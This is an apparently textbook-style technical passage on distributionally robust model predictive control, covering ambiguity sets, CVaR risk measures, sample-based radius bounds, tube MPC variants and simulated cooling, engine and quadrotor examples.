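Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single variable, the formula reduces to (μ − μ̂)² + (σ − σ̂)². The ambiguity set contains every distribution whose mean and covariance lie within a radius r of the estimates. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) gives conceptual, statistical and computational reasons for using this set.

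McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani use a version with the mean fixed at zero and all disturbances in a bounded set W. With r = 0.04, the ambiguity set in the cooling example allows standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.18. It contains the uniform distribution, whose standard deviation is 0.17, and excludes a disturbance that equals −0.3 or 0.3 with equal probability, whose standard deviation is 0.3.

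The Gelbrich distance never exceeds the W₂ distance, so a Gelbrich set contains the whole W₂ ball of the same radius, and usually more. A disturbance that is always ±0.14 has almost the same mean and variance as the records, so its Gelbrich distance is close to zero, but its W₂ distance is 0.078. Designers accept the extra caution because the Gelbrich distance is much easier to compute. It also suits MPC with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, where the expected cost depends on the disturbance only through its mean and covariance. In the controller of McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani, the ambiguity set affects only this cost. The state limits must hold for every disturbance in W, whatever its distribution.

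Sinkhorn sets deal with a different weakness. If P̂ comes from n samples, a worst-case distribution in a Wasserstein ball needs at most n + 1 distinct outcomes, which is implausible for a disturbance known to vary continuously. Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*, therefore add a second term to the transport cost c and require

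minimum over γ of E_γ[c(Z, Ẑ)] + κ·KL(γ, P̂ × ν) ≤ ρ

The distribution ν expresses prior knowledge about the disturbance, and P̂ × ν is the plan that sends every recorded value to an independent draw from ν. The radius ρ and the weight κ control the set's size, and increasing κ shrinks the set towards ν. If ν is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, the transport cost is distance and ρ = 0.2, the set contains the uniform distribution for every κ. For any κ above zero, it excludes every distribution that assigns positive probability to a single point, including the empirical distribution at its centre.

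The benefit depends on ν. If the engineer chooses a ν that gives no probability to disturbances above 0.25, the Sinkhorn set excludes them entirely, just as a KL ball around ν does. The set may also be empty if ρ is small and κ is large.

The table compares the sets with all outcomes confined to ±0.3. The sizes are illustrative and have different units, so a larger entry does not mean that kind of set is always more cautious.

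| Set | Size | Contains the uniform distribution? | Highest probability of w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distributions on the range | ±0.3 | Yes | 100% |
| Contamination | ε = 0.1 | No | 10% |
| Fixed mean and variance | 0 and 0.02 | No | 18% |
| Relative entropy, KL(P, P̂) | r = 0.11 | No | 0 |
| Wasserstein, p = 1 | r = 0.04 | Yes | 30% |
| Gelbrich, zero mean | r = 0.04 | Yes | 27% |
| Sinkhorn, uniform ν, κ above zero | ρ = 0.2 | Yes | 0, but values just below 0.3 are possible |

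### Risk measures are ambiguity sets in another form

A risk measure turns an uncertain loss into a single number. It is coherent if it meets four conditions. A loss that is larger in every outcome never has a smaller risk. Adding a fixed amount to the loss adds the same amount to the risk, and doubling the loss doubles the risk. Finally, the risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

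The worst expected loss over an ambiguity set 𝒫,

R(L) = supremum over P in 𝒫 of E_P[L],

meets all four. A theorem from mathematical finance gives the converse, that under a mild continuity condition every coherent risk measure is the worst expected loss over some set of distributions. An engineer who chooses a coherent risk measure has therefore also chosen an ambiguity set, perhaps without noticing.

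Conditional value at risk (CVaR) shows how this works. Suppose that under some plan the five recorded disturbances lead to losses of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10, each with probability 0.2. The expected loss is 3.4. CVaR at the 30 per cent level is the average loss in the worst 30 per cent of cases. Those cases consist of the loss of 10, with its full probability of 0.2, and half of the probability of the loss of 4:

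(0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 4)/0.3 = 8

The corresponding ambiguity set contains all probabilities qᵢ that add up to one and satisfy

0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/0.3

Each outcome can thus become at most 3⅓ times as probable as before, so the loss of 10 can have a probability of at most 2/3. The expected loss is highest when the loss of 10 has probability 2/3 and the loss of 4 has the remaining 1/3. This gives 20/3 + 4/3 = 8, the same number. *A General Framework for Learning-Based Distributionally Robust MPC of Markov Jump Systems* (Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2021) uses a third form, which minimises t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/0.3 over a threshold t. The best threshold here is 4, which gives 4 + 1.2/0.3 = 8.

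Like relative entropy, CVaR only reweights outcomes, so CVaR computed from the engineer's ten records does not account for a disturbance of 0.3. An ε-contamination set includes that possibility, because its risk measure is (1 − ε) times the expected loss plus ε times the worst possible loss.

Controllers often use CVaR in place of a chance constraint. If the CVaR of the temperature at level α is no higher than 10, the probability of exceeding 10 is at most α. The reverse is not true, so the CVaR constraint is stricter and reduces performance somewhat. Under the recorded distribution with α = 30 per cent, a healthy cooler needs u = 1.6 for the chance constraint and 1.67 for CVaR. CVaR makes the optimisation easier, though, because chance constraints generally make the problem nonconvex, whereas with finitely many outcomes CVaR adds only linear constraints in auxiliary variables.

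Schuurmans and Patrinos stress that the two ways of arriving at the same optimisation problem come with different guarantees. Choosing a risk measure for its degree of caution defines an ambiguity set around an estimated distribution, but that set is not guaranteed to contain the true distribution. To claim that it does, the engineer has to derive the set's size from data.

### Setting the radius from samples

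A concentration bound states how far an empirical distribution is likely to be from the true one. The engineer chooses a small failure probability β and makes the radius large enough that the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. For a disturbance with d possible values and m independent samples, Schuurmans and Patrinos give

total variation radius: √[(d log 2 − log β)/(2m)]

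KL(P̂, P) radius: (d log m − log β)/m

Suppose w can take the seven values from −0.3 to 0.3 in steps of 0.1, and β = 0.05. With ten samples the total variation radius is 0.63, so the set allows almost two thirds of the probability to move anywhere. With 1,000 samples the radius is 0.063. The KL radius falls from 1.9 to 0.05 over the same increase in samples, and the KL radius of 0.11 used above would need about 410.

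The KL bound holds only with P̂ as the first argument. If a disturbance value of 0.3 has a true probability of 10 per cent, there is a 35 per cent chance that it appears in none of ten records. KL(P, P̂) is then infinite, so no finite radius could give 95 per cent confidence. For a continuous disturbance, the KL divergence is infinite in both directions, because the empirical distribution puts all its probability on single points, where the true distribution puts none. The engineer must then group the data into bins, use a smooth reference distribution or choose a different distance.

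An ambiguity set can be useful without containing the true distribution. Kuhn and colleagues report that likelihood sets with a radius that shrinks like 1/m can give valid upper confidence bounds on a particular expected loss, even for continuous variables. However, these results hold as the number of samples grows large, while the formulas above hold for any number of samples.

Wasserstein balls can contain a continuous true distribution, but the number of samples they need grows quickly with dimension. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Comparing structured ambiguity sets for stochastic optimization*, give a typical bound of

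r ≤ K/N^(1/max{d, 2p})

for N samples of a disturbance with d components. With p = 1 and one or two components, halving the radius takes four times as many samples. With ten components it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many. The reason is geometric. Ten evenly spaced points cover a line at a spacing of one tenth, but the same spacing takes 1,000 points in a cube and ten billion in ten dimensions. However the samples fall, much of the true distribution lies far from all of them.

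The constant K matters too. Suppose three coolers have disturbances between −0.3 and 0.3, and the engineer wants 95 per cent confidence. The formula of Chaouach and colleagues then gives a radius of about 10.5/N^(1/3). With up to about 1,000 samples, a ball of this radius contains every distribution on the cube. Reaching a radius of 0.04 takes about 18 million samples. The formula gives only an upper bound, so a much smaller ball may well contain the true distribution, but the formula does not guarantee this.

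If the components are independent, the engineer can build a separate ball for each and combine them, and the rate then depends on the largest component instead of the whole vector. Chaouach and colleagues compare two such constructions. One contains only distributions with independent components, while the other is somewhat larger but convex, which makes the worst case tractable for many more loss functions. They test the convex set on the probability that at least one of several drones reaches a target, with 18 samples in each of 30 trials. The guaranteed probability usually exceeded the required minimum, but it rarely did with a single Wasserstein ball. The guarantees for both constructions require independence, which would not hold for three coolers in the same hot room.

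Moment sets avoid most of this growth because errors in an estimated mean and covariance shrink roughly like 1/√N in any dimension. But unlike a Wasserstein ball, a moment set does not converge to the true distribution as data accumulates.

Even with a correct radius, the ambiguity set has a probability β of not containing the true distribution, so a chance constraint must be tighter to allow for this. To keep the overall probability of a violation below α, Schuurmans and Patrinos require the violation probability to be at most (α − β)/(1 − β) under every distribution in the set. This limit is 9.1 per cent when α = 10 per cent and β = 1 per cent.

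All these bounds also assume that the samples are independent draws of w, but the cooling controller infers w from a prediction that depends on θ. If the engineer assumes a healthy cooler but the cooler is degraded, every record taken at u = 2 is too high by 0.8, and collecting more records shrinks the radius around the wrong distribution.

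## Planning against the worst model in the set

Once an engineer has settled on a set of models, the controller must plan against all of them at once. For a bounded set, the controller chooses the plan whose worst case is least bad.

### The min–max problem

Let Θ be the set of possible parameters and W the set of possible disturbances. The controller chooses π to minimise

max over θ in Θ and w in Wᴺ of [ℓ(x(0|k), u(0|k)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1|k), u(N−1|k)) + Φ(x(N|k))]

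where u(i|k) = π_i(x(0|k), …, x(i|k)), and every limit must hold for every θ in Θ and every sequence of disturbances in W. Here θ stays the same over the whole plan. If it could change at every step, the worst case would be at least as bad.

Each π_i is a policy, a rule that turns the readings available at step i into an input. A simpler controller fixes all N inputs in advance. A fixed input is a policy that gives the same input for every possible reading, so the best policies never have a higher worst-case cost than the best fixed sequence.

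Sometimes only a policy can solve the problem. Suppose the machine must also stay above 8, and the controller knows that the cooler is healthy. Under any fixed sequence, the range of possible temperatures widens by 0.6 per step. After four steps the range is 2.4 wide, but the permitted band is 2 wide, so no fixed sequence of four inputs works. The policy u = x − 7 aims for 9 at every step and keeps the temperature between 8.7 and 9.3 indefinitely.

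If the cooler may also be degraded, no fixed sequence of inputs is guaranteed to keep the state in the band for even two steps, wherever in the band it starts. A policy still works because it can respond to readings. At x = 9 and u = 2.5, the next reading will be between 8.2 and 8.8 if the cooler is healthy and between 9.2 and 9.8 if it is degraded. These ranges don't overlap, so the reading identifies the cooler's condition and the policy can choose the second input accordingly.

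An MPC controller that plans fixed sequences still reacts to disturbances, because it measures and replans. But its optimiser does not account for those later corrections. *Decentralized Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Power System Oscillation Damping* (2019) gives this as the reason min–max MPC over fixed sequences can be needlessly conservative.

Optimising over all policies is generally intractable, as *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020) points out. Even in the cooling example, ten steps with two extreme disturbances each and two possible coolers give 2,048 trajectories. Practical schemes therefore search a smaller family of policies. *Data-Driven Min-Max MPC for Linear Systems* (2023) restricts the search to linear feedback, u = Fx, and takes the worst case over every linear model consistent with the recorded data. The controller then solves a semidefinite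 program, a convex problem with matrix constraints. The paper proves recursive feasibility, constraint satisfaction and exponential stability.

### Tube MPC

Tube MPC goes further and usually fixes the feedback before the controller starts. For a linear system x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k), it has five parts:

- The central trajectory, often called the nominal one, follows z(k+1) = Az(k) + Bv(k), with no disturbance.
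- The ancillary feedback u = v + K(x − z) pulls the real state back towards the central one.
- The error e = x − z then follows e(k+1) = (A + BK)e(k) + w(k). The error set S is large enough that an error inside it stays inside it for every w in W.
- The tightened limits require that z + e lies in X and v + Ke lies in U for every e in S.
- The terminal set lies within the tightened limits, and some permitted v keeps z inside it.

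The optimiser chooses only z and v, neither of which depends on the disturbance. The central trajectory therefore follows the plan exactly, and the shifted plan stays feasible just as it does for an exact model. If the central trajectory converges to the target, the real state ends up within S of it. The constraints hold for every disturbance in W, but the objective normally measures performance along the central trajectory instead of worst-case performance.

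In the cooling example, both θ and w are uncertain. Let the central trajectory assume a degraded cooler, so that z(k+1) = z(k) + 2 − 0.6v(k), and let the feedback be u = v + e, which adds one unit of effort for each unit the temperature is above z. If the cooler is degraded, the error follows e(k+1) = 0.4e(k) + w(k). Starting from zero, it can reach 0.3 after one step, 0.42 after two and 0.468 after three, and it never exceeds 0.5. If the cooler is healthy, e(k+1) = −0.4v(k) + w(k), which never exceeds 0.3, so the same margins cover both coolers. Large negative errors are harmless because the temperature has no lower limit. If the formula gives a negative u, the controller switches the cooler off.

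The central trajectory must stay below 10 minus the margin, and v below 4 minus the margin. The table shows the results of the plan that cools as little as these limits permit, first with a degraded cooler and the worst disturbance at every step, then with a healthy cooler and no disturbance.

| Step | Margin | Central z | Planned v | Degraded, w = 0.3: x | u | Healthy, w = 0: x | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
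| 0 | 0 | 9.50 | 3.00 | 9.50 | 3.00 | 9.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 9.70 | 3.53 | 10.00 | 3.83 | 8.50 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 9.58 | 3.41 | 10.00 | 3.83 | 8.17 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 9.53 | 3.37 | 10.00 | 3.83 | 8.17 | 2.00 |

In the worst case the machine sits exactly at the limit and never passes it.

Recursive feasibility depends on whether the cooler has spare capacity. As before, a degraded cooler at full effort lowers the temperature by 0.1 per step under the worst disturbance. The plan has the same margin, since the feedback may need up to 0.5 units of effort, which leaves 3.5 for v, and at v = 3.5 the central temperature changes by 2 − 2.1 = −0.1. Some permitted v therefore always keeps z inside the terminal set z ≤ 9.5, so the shifted plan can always be extended by one more step. With a cooler weaker than θ = 0.575, the temperature could rise even at full effort and the argument would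 fail.

The healthy machine settles at 8.17, although an equally safe controller that replans from each reading lets it settle at 8.9. The difference arises because the central trajectory has to stay near 9.5 even when the thermometer shows 8.17, and the feedback keeps the real temperature a fixed distance below that trajectory. *Synthesis of constrained robust feedback policies and model predictive control* (2023) describes some conservatism as unavoidable when engineers compute the feedback offline. *Once upon a time step* (2023) attributes conservatism to a different feature of tube MPC, the requirement that the planned trajectory satisfy the limits under every possible perturbation over the whole horizon, even though the controller will carry out only the first step.

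In the cooling example, restarting the central trajectory at each reading, with fresh margins, removes the extra cooling. The first input becomes (x − 7.7)/0.6, exactly the input needed to keep the next reading at or below 10 with either cooler.

### From a chance constraint to a finite convex problem

When the set contains distributions instead of disturbances, the limit usually becomes a distributionally robust chance constraint. Let g be the largest amount by which any planned state exceeds any of its limits, so that g ≤ 0 means that all limits hold. The constraint is then

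P(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α for every P in the ambiguity set.

This is hard to handle directly, because the set contains infinitely many distributions and the constraint is generally nonconvex. Chen and Doerschel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies*, turn it into a finite set of linear inequalities for a Wasserstein ball with p = 1. The ball has radius r and is centred on n recorded disturbance sequences ŵᵢ. The derivation has four steps:

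1. Replace the probability by CVaR and require that the CVaR of g at level α is at most zero for every P in the ball. This implies the chance constraint but is stricter.
2. Write CVaR as a minimum over a threshold t, and swap this minimum with the maximum over P. The condition becomes: for some t, t + (1/α) · max over P of E_P[max(g − t, 0)] ≤ 0. The swap is valid because the expression is convex in t and the disturbances are bounded.
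3. Replace the maximum over P by its dual, a minimum over a single multiplier λ ≥ 0 of λr + (1/n)Σsᵢ. Each sᵢ is the largest value of max(g(w) − t, 0) − λ‖w − ŵᵢ‖ over all w in W. In words, an adversary may move each record to a more harmful place but pays λ per unit of distance. This requires that the loss does not grow faster than the distance, which is automatic for bounded W.
4. Replace the search for the worst w by linear inequalities. This works if W is a polytope, meaning a region with flat sides, if g is the largest of finitely many linear functions of w, and if the distance adds up the absolute differences of the components.

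Only the first step is an approximation. With a quadratic cost, the controller solves a quadratic program, as it would without any ambiguity set.

For a healthy cooler at x = 9.5, with the ten recorded disturbances from before and α = 30 per cent, g = 1.5 − u + w, and CVaR under the records alone gave u = 1.67. A ball of radius r = 0.01 adds r/α = 0.033 to the CVaR and raises the effort to 1.70. In the dual problem, this corresponds to t = 0.1 − (u − 1.5) and λ = 1. With the radius of 0.04 used earlier, the effort is 1.80, the same as for a hard limit. That radius is just large enough to move all of the worst 30 per cent of the probability to w = 0.3, so the records no longer reduce the effort.

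### Feedback that the optimiser can adjust

Chen and Doerschel also let the optimiser choose the feedback. The planned input is

u(i|k) = c(i) + K(0,i)w(0|k) + … + K(i−1,i)w(i−1|k)

so it depends linearly on the disturbances that have occurred since the plan began. The controller can work these out from its readings because it knows A and B. The optimiser chooses both the fixed part c and the gains K. As *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, optimising gains on the state is a highly nonconvex problem even for linear systems, but gains on the disturbances give an equivalent convex problem with more variables.

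Tube MPC with a fixed gain is a special case of this feedback, so the new controller can start from every state that the tube controller can. The feedback is still not the best possible policy. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC* (2022) includes an example in which the best input depends on the last two disturbances, each between −1 and 1. The best input is 1 if both are −1, and 0 at the other three corners of the square of possible disturbances. No affine function takes these four values, because its values at each pair of opposite corners must have the same sum, and here the sums are 1 and 0.

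Recursive feasibility is harder to obtain with chance constraints than with hard ones. If a plan accepts a 10 per cent chance of violation, an unlucky disturbance may leave no feasible plan. Chen and Doerschel therefore add constraints for every t up to the horizon, so that the later states satisfy the limits with the required probability whatever the first t disturbances are. They also require the terminal set to be invariant under every disturbance in W. With these additions they prove recursive feasibility, but they acknowledge that the extra constraints and variables add considerably to the computation.

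They tested the controller in simulation on a petrol engine that ignites its fuel by compression. The timing of combustion had to stay between 4 and 11 degrees of crank angle, with α = 10 per cent and a horizon of four steps. Over 60 runs, the new controller exceeded the upper limit in 1.52 per cent of samples and fell below the lower one in 0.99 per cent, compared with 2.07 and 0.77 per cent respectively for tube MPC with the same ambiguity set. The variance of the timing fell from 2.43 to 2.26. The improvement is modest. Both controllers stayed far below the permitted 10 per cent, which suggests that much of the conservatism comes from something other than the fixed gain.

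The ambiguity set in this test also has little statistical backing. Chen and Doerschel used 15 recorded sequences and set the radius to 0.008 without deriving it from a concentration bound. The disturbance has two components over four steps, which makes eight dimensions. At the rate given earlier for Wasserstein balls, halving the radius would therefore take 256 times as many samples.

### Ambiguity Tube MPC

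The schemes so far turn the ambiguity set into margins or inequalities. In *Ambiguity Tube MPC*, Wu, Villanueva and Houska (2022) instead plan with sets of probability distributions over the state. Their main aim was a stability theory that covers tube MPC, stochastic MPC and everything in between.

The plan starts with a set P₀ that contains the distribution with all its probability on the measured state. Let Ω be the ambiguity set for the disturbance. For each step i, the controller chooses a feedback law μ_i, and P_{i+1} must contain every next-state distribution that μ_i can produce from a state distribution in P_i and a disturbance distribution in Ω. The sequence P₀, …, P_N is the ambiguity tube. The scheme reduces to min–max or tube MPC if Ω contains every distribution on W, and to stochastic MPC if Ω contains a single distribution.

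One set of distributions covers another if its worst expected loss is at least as high for every Lipschitz continuous loss function, meaning one whose rate of change is bounded. A set can therefore cover distributions it does not contain. For instance, a set of two distributions also covers their 50–50 mixture, because the mixture's expected loss is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the larger one. This lets the controller use simpler sets.

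For a disturbed system, the optimal cost V cannot fall at every step, because an unlucky disturbance may raise it. Wu and colleagues prove that V is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its current value. Write J(P) for the optimal worst-case cost when all the controller knows is that the state's distribution lies in P. The proof runs as follows:

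- Some feedback law must lower the terminal cost by at least the stage cost, for every set of state distributions. As in nominal MPC, this implies J(P₁) ≤ V(x(k)).
- The next state's true distribution p is one of those that P₁ covers, so J({p}) ≤ J(P₁).
- The controller will measure the next state before it replans, and on average this cannot raise the cost. The expected value of V(x(k+1)) is therefore at most J({p}).

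This example illustrates the last step, which is the least familiar. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be 9 or 10, the cooler is healthy, there is no disturbance, and the cost is the squared difference between the next temperature and 9. If the planned law applies the same effort at both temperatures, the best effort is 2.5 and the expected cost is 0.25. A controller that reads the thermometer first applies an effort of 2 if the temperature is 9 and 3 if it is 10, so the cost is zero.

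Together, these inequalities imply that the expected cost does not rise, whichever distributions in Ω the disturbances follow. V is lowest on a target set Y*. If the state starts close enough to Y*, V starts close to its minimum and is unlikely to become large, so the state is close to Y* with high probability at each later step. If the stage cost is also positive whenever the state may be outside Y*, the probability of being in Y* tends to one.

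The theorems assume Lipschitz dynamics, bounded disturbances that are independent over time, and costs that respect the ordering of the sets. They do not guarantee that the state stays within its limits, because the scheme treats a violation as a cost. Wu and colleagues penalise the expected distance beyond the limit with a weight τ. In their two-dimensional nonlinear example, they treat the nonlinear term as a bounded disturbance of unknown distribution. With τ = 0.1, the state slightly overshot its limit in some runs, and with τ = 10 the violations were much smaller. The state typically reached Y* within three to eight steps with either weight.

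The stage cost must also be zero everywhere in Y*, because disturbances keep the state moving around inside it. An ordinary quadratic cost does not meet this requirement. Wu and colleagues suggest switching to a fixed linear controller inside Y*.

### Disturbances without a known bound

Tube MPC, Ambiguity Tube MPC and the disturbance-affine scheme all need a bounded W. Two other schemes from 2026 do not, but they lose different guarantees as a result.

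In *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control*, Zheng, Huang and Zhu (2026) keep every planning problem feasible by turning the state limits into penalties. The first stage chooses the inputs. The second stage computes a weighted sum of the violations that a disturbance would cause, and the controller minimises the worst expected sum over a Wasserstein ball of disturbance distributions. They measure distance in this ball by a disturbance's effect on the limits, so the worst distribution concentrates on the disturbances that matter most for a violation. They call the tightening adaptive because the penalty pushes the plan away from a limit when it is close and has little effect when it is far away. The disturbance's mean and covariance may change over time within fixed bounds.

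The resulting problem is nonconvex in general. Zheng and colleagues solve it with a cutting-plane algorithm, which adds one violated inequality at a time, and prove that it stops after finitely many iterations. They also bound the long-run average cost, assuming that the true distribution lies in the ball at every time step and that a standard linear controller stays within the input limits. At the starting state of their simulation, that controller would apply an input of about 5.6 against a limit of 1, so the bound does not seem to cover the run from its beginning. The simulation shows occasional violations when the disturbances are large, and a heavier penalty reduces them but raises the average cost.

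Sun, Cescon and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets*, keep an explicit limit on risk. They use the tube decomposition x = z + e and u = v + Ke but never reset z to the measured state. The error then follows the same equation whatever the optimiser does, so they can compute in advance how uncertainty about its distribution grows. If the disturbance lies in a Gelbrich set with mean zero, covariance Σ̂ and radius ρ, the error after t steps lies in another Gelbrich set, with

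Σ_e(t+1) = (A + BK)Σ_e(t)(A + BK)ᵀ + Σ̂

ρ_e(t+1) = ρ_e(t) + ‖(A + BK)ᵗ‖ρ

where both start at zero. A limit hᵀx ≤ b on the real state becomes

hᵀz(t) ≤ b − √((1 − α)/α) · √(hᵀΣ_e(t)h) − ρ_e(t)‖h‖/√α

The first deduction would be needed even if the mean and covariance were exactly right, while the second is needed because of the ambiguity set. For a healthy cooler with u = v + e, the error is the last disturbance. With the recorded variance of 0.02 and α = 10 per cent, the first deduction is 0.42, and the second is 0.13 for a radius of 0.04. The controller then applies 2.05 at x = 9.5, more than the 1.80 needed to enforce a hard limit when the engineer knows that w never exceeds 0.3.

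All of these margins come from offline calculations, so the controller still solves an ordinary quadratic program. Disturbances of any size leave the central trajectory unchanged, so the shifted plan stays feasible. Sun and colleagues prove that each CVaR limit holds at each time step for every distribution in the set. However, the guarantee averages over everything that might have happened since the start. Once a gust has pushed a drone close to a wall, the risk at the next step can be well above α. The proof also requires independent and identically distributed disturbances. A gust that pushes the drone the same way for several steps is not covered, unless it is a constant bias within the ambiguity set.

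| Scheme | Feasible at every step? | What it guarantees about the state limits | Stability or cost result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube MPC | Yes | Hold for every w in W | Converges to a set around the target | Known linear dynamics, bounded w |
| Ambiguity Tube MPC | Yes, as limits are penalties | Nothing explicit | Stable in probability for every distribution in Ω | Lipschitz dynamics, bounded independent w |
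| Disturbance-affine | Yes, with the added constraints | Planned chance constraints hold for every distribution in the ball | Bound on average cost | Known linear dynamics, bounded i.i.d. w with mean zero |
| Two-stage | Yes, as limits are penalties | Nothing explicit | Bound on average cost | Known linear dynamics, independent w with bounded moments |
| Gelbrich | Yes | Each CVaR limit holds at each step, as judged from the start | None proved | Known linear dynamics, i.i.d. w in the Gelbrich set |

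In the table, "i.i.d." means independent and identically distributed. All feasibility results in the table except those for the penalty schemes require the first planning problem to have a solution.

The three schemes from 2026 treat A and B as known, so a set of distributions around past records of w would not normally protect against a degraded cooler. The engineer still has to include θ in the set or treat the cooler's shortfall as part of w.

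### A quadrotor flying into a corner

Sun and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The quadrotor starts at rest, and its target is the point where a wall meets the floor, 3.5 metres across and 1.6 metres down. A constant wind blows towards the wall and the floor. The linear model has six states and two inputs, and each of the 16 limits has a CVaR constraint at the 20 per cent level. The controller replans every 0.1 seconds over a horizon of 20 steps.

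The assumed disturbance has mean zero, and the radius of the ambiguity set is 0.006, about 14 per cent of the disturbance's overall standard deviation. Sun and colleagues shifted the true mean and covariance from the assumed ones by 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the radius. For each shift they tried four distributions: Gaussian, Student-t, Laplace and one with two peaks. They simulated 2,000 flights of 80 steps for each of the 16 combinations and gave all controllers the same disturbances.

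The comparison covers five controllers that differ only in their margins. The first is the new controller, and the second treats the assumed mean and covariance as correct. The third inflates the covariance as far as the Gelbrich set allows but ignores any shift in the mean. The fourth uses a Wasserstein ball of the same radius around a Gaussian, and the fifth uses the true mean and covariance, which a real controller would not know. The table shows the results for Student-t disturbances on the boundary of the Gelbrich set. A positive CVaR means that the controller exceeded the risk limit.

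| Controller's margins | Worst CVaR of a state limit | Highest frequency of violation | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelbrich set | −0.065 | 0.45% | 17.4% |
| Assumed mean and covariance | +0.013 | 14% | 0 |
| Inflated covariance | +0.001 | 9.2% | 0.7% |
| Wasserstein ball | −0.042 | 1.2% | 14.6% |
| True mean and covariance | −0.012 | 3.2% | 1.1% |

In this case the controller with the Gelbrich set ended up with a margin of 0.45 metres from the wall, against 0.10 metres for the controller that treated its assumptions as exact. After the first four seconds, about 12 per cent of the second controller's flights were beyond the wall at any given time, and none of the Gelbrich controller's were. Across all 16 combinations, the Gelbrich controller stayed within every risk limit, with a cost 17 to 18 per cent higher than the other controller's. The other controller exceeded the limit whenever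 the shift was at least as large as the radius. The shape of the distribution made little difference.

The controller without an ambiguity set performed better than the wall crossings suggest. Its highest violation frequency in the table is 14 per cent, below the 20 per cent that the corresponding chance constraint would allow. It narrowly failed the stricter CVaR test.

The Gelbrich controller, however, was more cautious than these disturbances required. It stayed within the limits even when the true moments were outside its set, and a controller given the true moments met the same limits for less than 2 per cent extra cost. Part of the Gelbrich controller's 17 to 18 per cent extra cost comes from the set-up, because the target lies on the wall and floor limits and every centimetre of margin adds to the cost. The Wasserstein controller had a slightly lower cost and also kept within the risk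 limit in the table, although the Student-t distribution lies outside its ball and Sun and colleagues prove no CVaR guarantee for that controller.

Inflating the covariance adds some margin in every direction. This was not enough because the steady wind shifts the mean, and the shift grows in one direction until the feedback balances the wind.

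## What planning against a set gains and what it costs

By definition, the best plan against an ambiguity set is the permitted plan with the lowest worst-case cost. But the controller applies only the plan's first input before computing a new plan, so a better plan doesn't always improve closed-loop performance, which is measured by the cost incurred as the system runs.

McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani found conditions under which the ambiguity set makes no difference to that cost in the long run. Their controller uses a Gelbrich ambiguity set that affects only the expected cost. When the set's radius is zero, the controller uses its assumed covariance as given and becomes stochastic MPC. If the assumed covariance is also zero, it becomes robust MPC with an objective that does not account for disturbances. Their theorems therefore cover all three controllers.

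### Why the long-run cost can be the same

The system is linear, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + Gw(k), with known matrices. The disturbances have mean zero and are independent over time, and the target is x = 0. The stage cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu and the terminal cost is xᵀPx, where P solves the Riccati equation

P = AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA + Q

Engineers often choose this P because xᵀPx is the lowest possible cost of bringing the undisturbed system to its target when no limit is active. The feedback u = Kx, with K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA, achieves this cost. The terminal set X_f must contain a region around the target. Inside X_f, this feedback must satisfy every limit and keep the state in X_f for every disturbance in W.

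With this P, the expected cost of any plan is the sum of three terms:

- xᵀPx, which depends only on the measured state;
- the sum over all steps of E[(u − Kx)ᵀ(R + BᵀPB)(u − Kx)], which is zero if the plan always uses u = Kx;
- the sum over all steps of tr(GᵀPGΣ), where Σ is the covariance of the disturbance.

The covariance adds an amount to the cost that no plan can change. The feedback u = Kx is therefore the best choice for every covariance, so planning for the worst covariance leads to the same feedback. Inside X_f, all three controllers apply the same input.

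The three controllers may differ outside X_f, because a constraint can rule out u = Kx there. But with probability one the state eventually enters X_f and stays there, if the disturbances are identically distributed and arbitrarily small ones have positive probability. Costs incurred before then don't affect the average over infinite time, so the long-run average cost is tr(GᵀPGΣ) for all three controllers, where Σ is the true covariance.

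Suppose the cooler is known to be healthy and the controller should hold the machine near 8, with a stage cost of (x − 8)² + (u − 2)². The Riccati equation gives P = 1.618 and the feedback u = 2 + 0.618(x − 8). At any temperature between 6 and 10, this feedback stays within the limits and keeps the temperature in that range. The long-run average cost is 1.618 times the variance of w. This cost is 0.032 for the recorded variance of 0.02 and 0.049 if w is uniform. The average cost is no higher for a controller that assumes the wrong variance than for one that assumes the right one.

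McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani also prove a guarantee under a weaker condition, which requires only that some linear feedback lowers the terminal cost fast enough and keeps the state in X_f. Under this condition, the long-run average cost for every distribution in the ambiguity set is at most the largest value of tr(GᵀPGΣ) over the set. Setting P to the Riccati solution gives the lowest such bound, so they recommend this choice wherever it is possible. With this P, stochastic and robust MPC also satisfy the bound, even though they do not plan for it.

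### Two examples with the target on a limit

The Riccati choice generally fails when the target is on or very near a limit, because u = Kx would then break the limit after some disturbances. Such targets are common in chemical plants, which often run close to a maximum flow rate to increase output. Both of McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani's numerical examples have targets like this, so the ambiguity set could affect their results.

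The smaller example has two states and two inputs. The cost function heavily penalizes deviations of the second state, and the input that acts on that state directly can only push it upwards. To protect against upward disturbances, the stochastic controller holds the first state slightly below its target, which pulls the second state down. The distributionally robust controller plans for larger disturbances and holds the first state even lower. It had the lowest average cost over 100 simulated runs, followed by stochastic and then robust MPC. But it also kept the state furthest from the target on average, and the state doesn't settle at the target even without disturbances.

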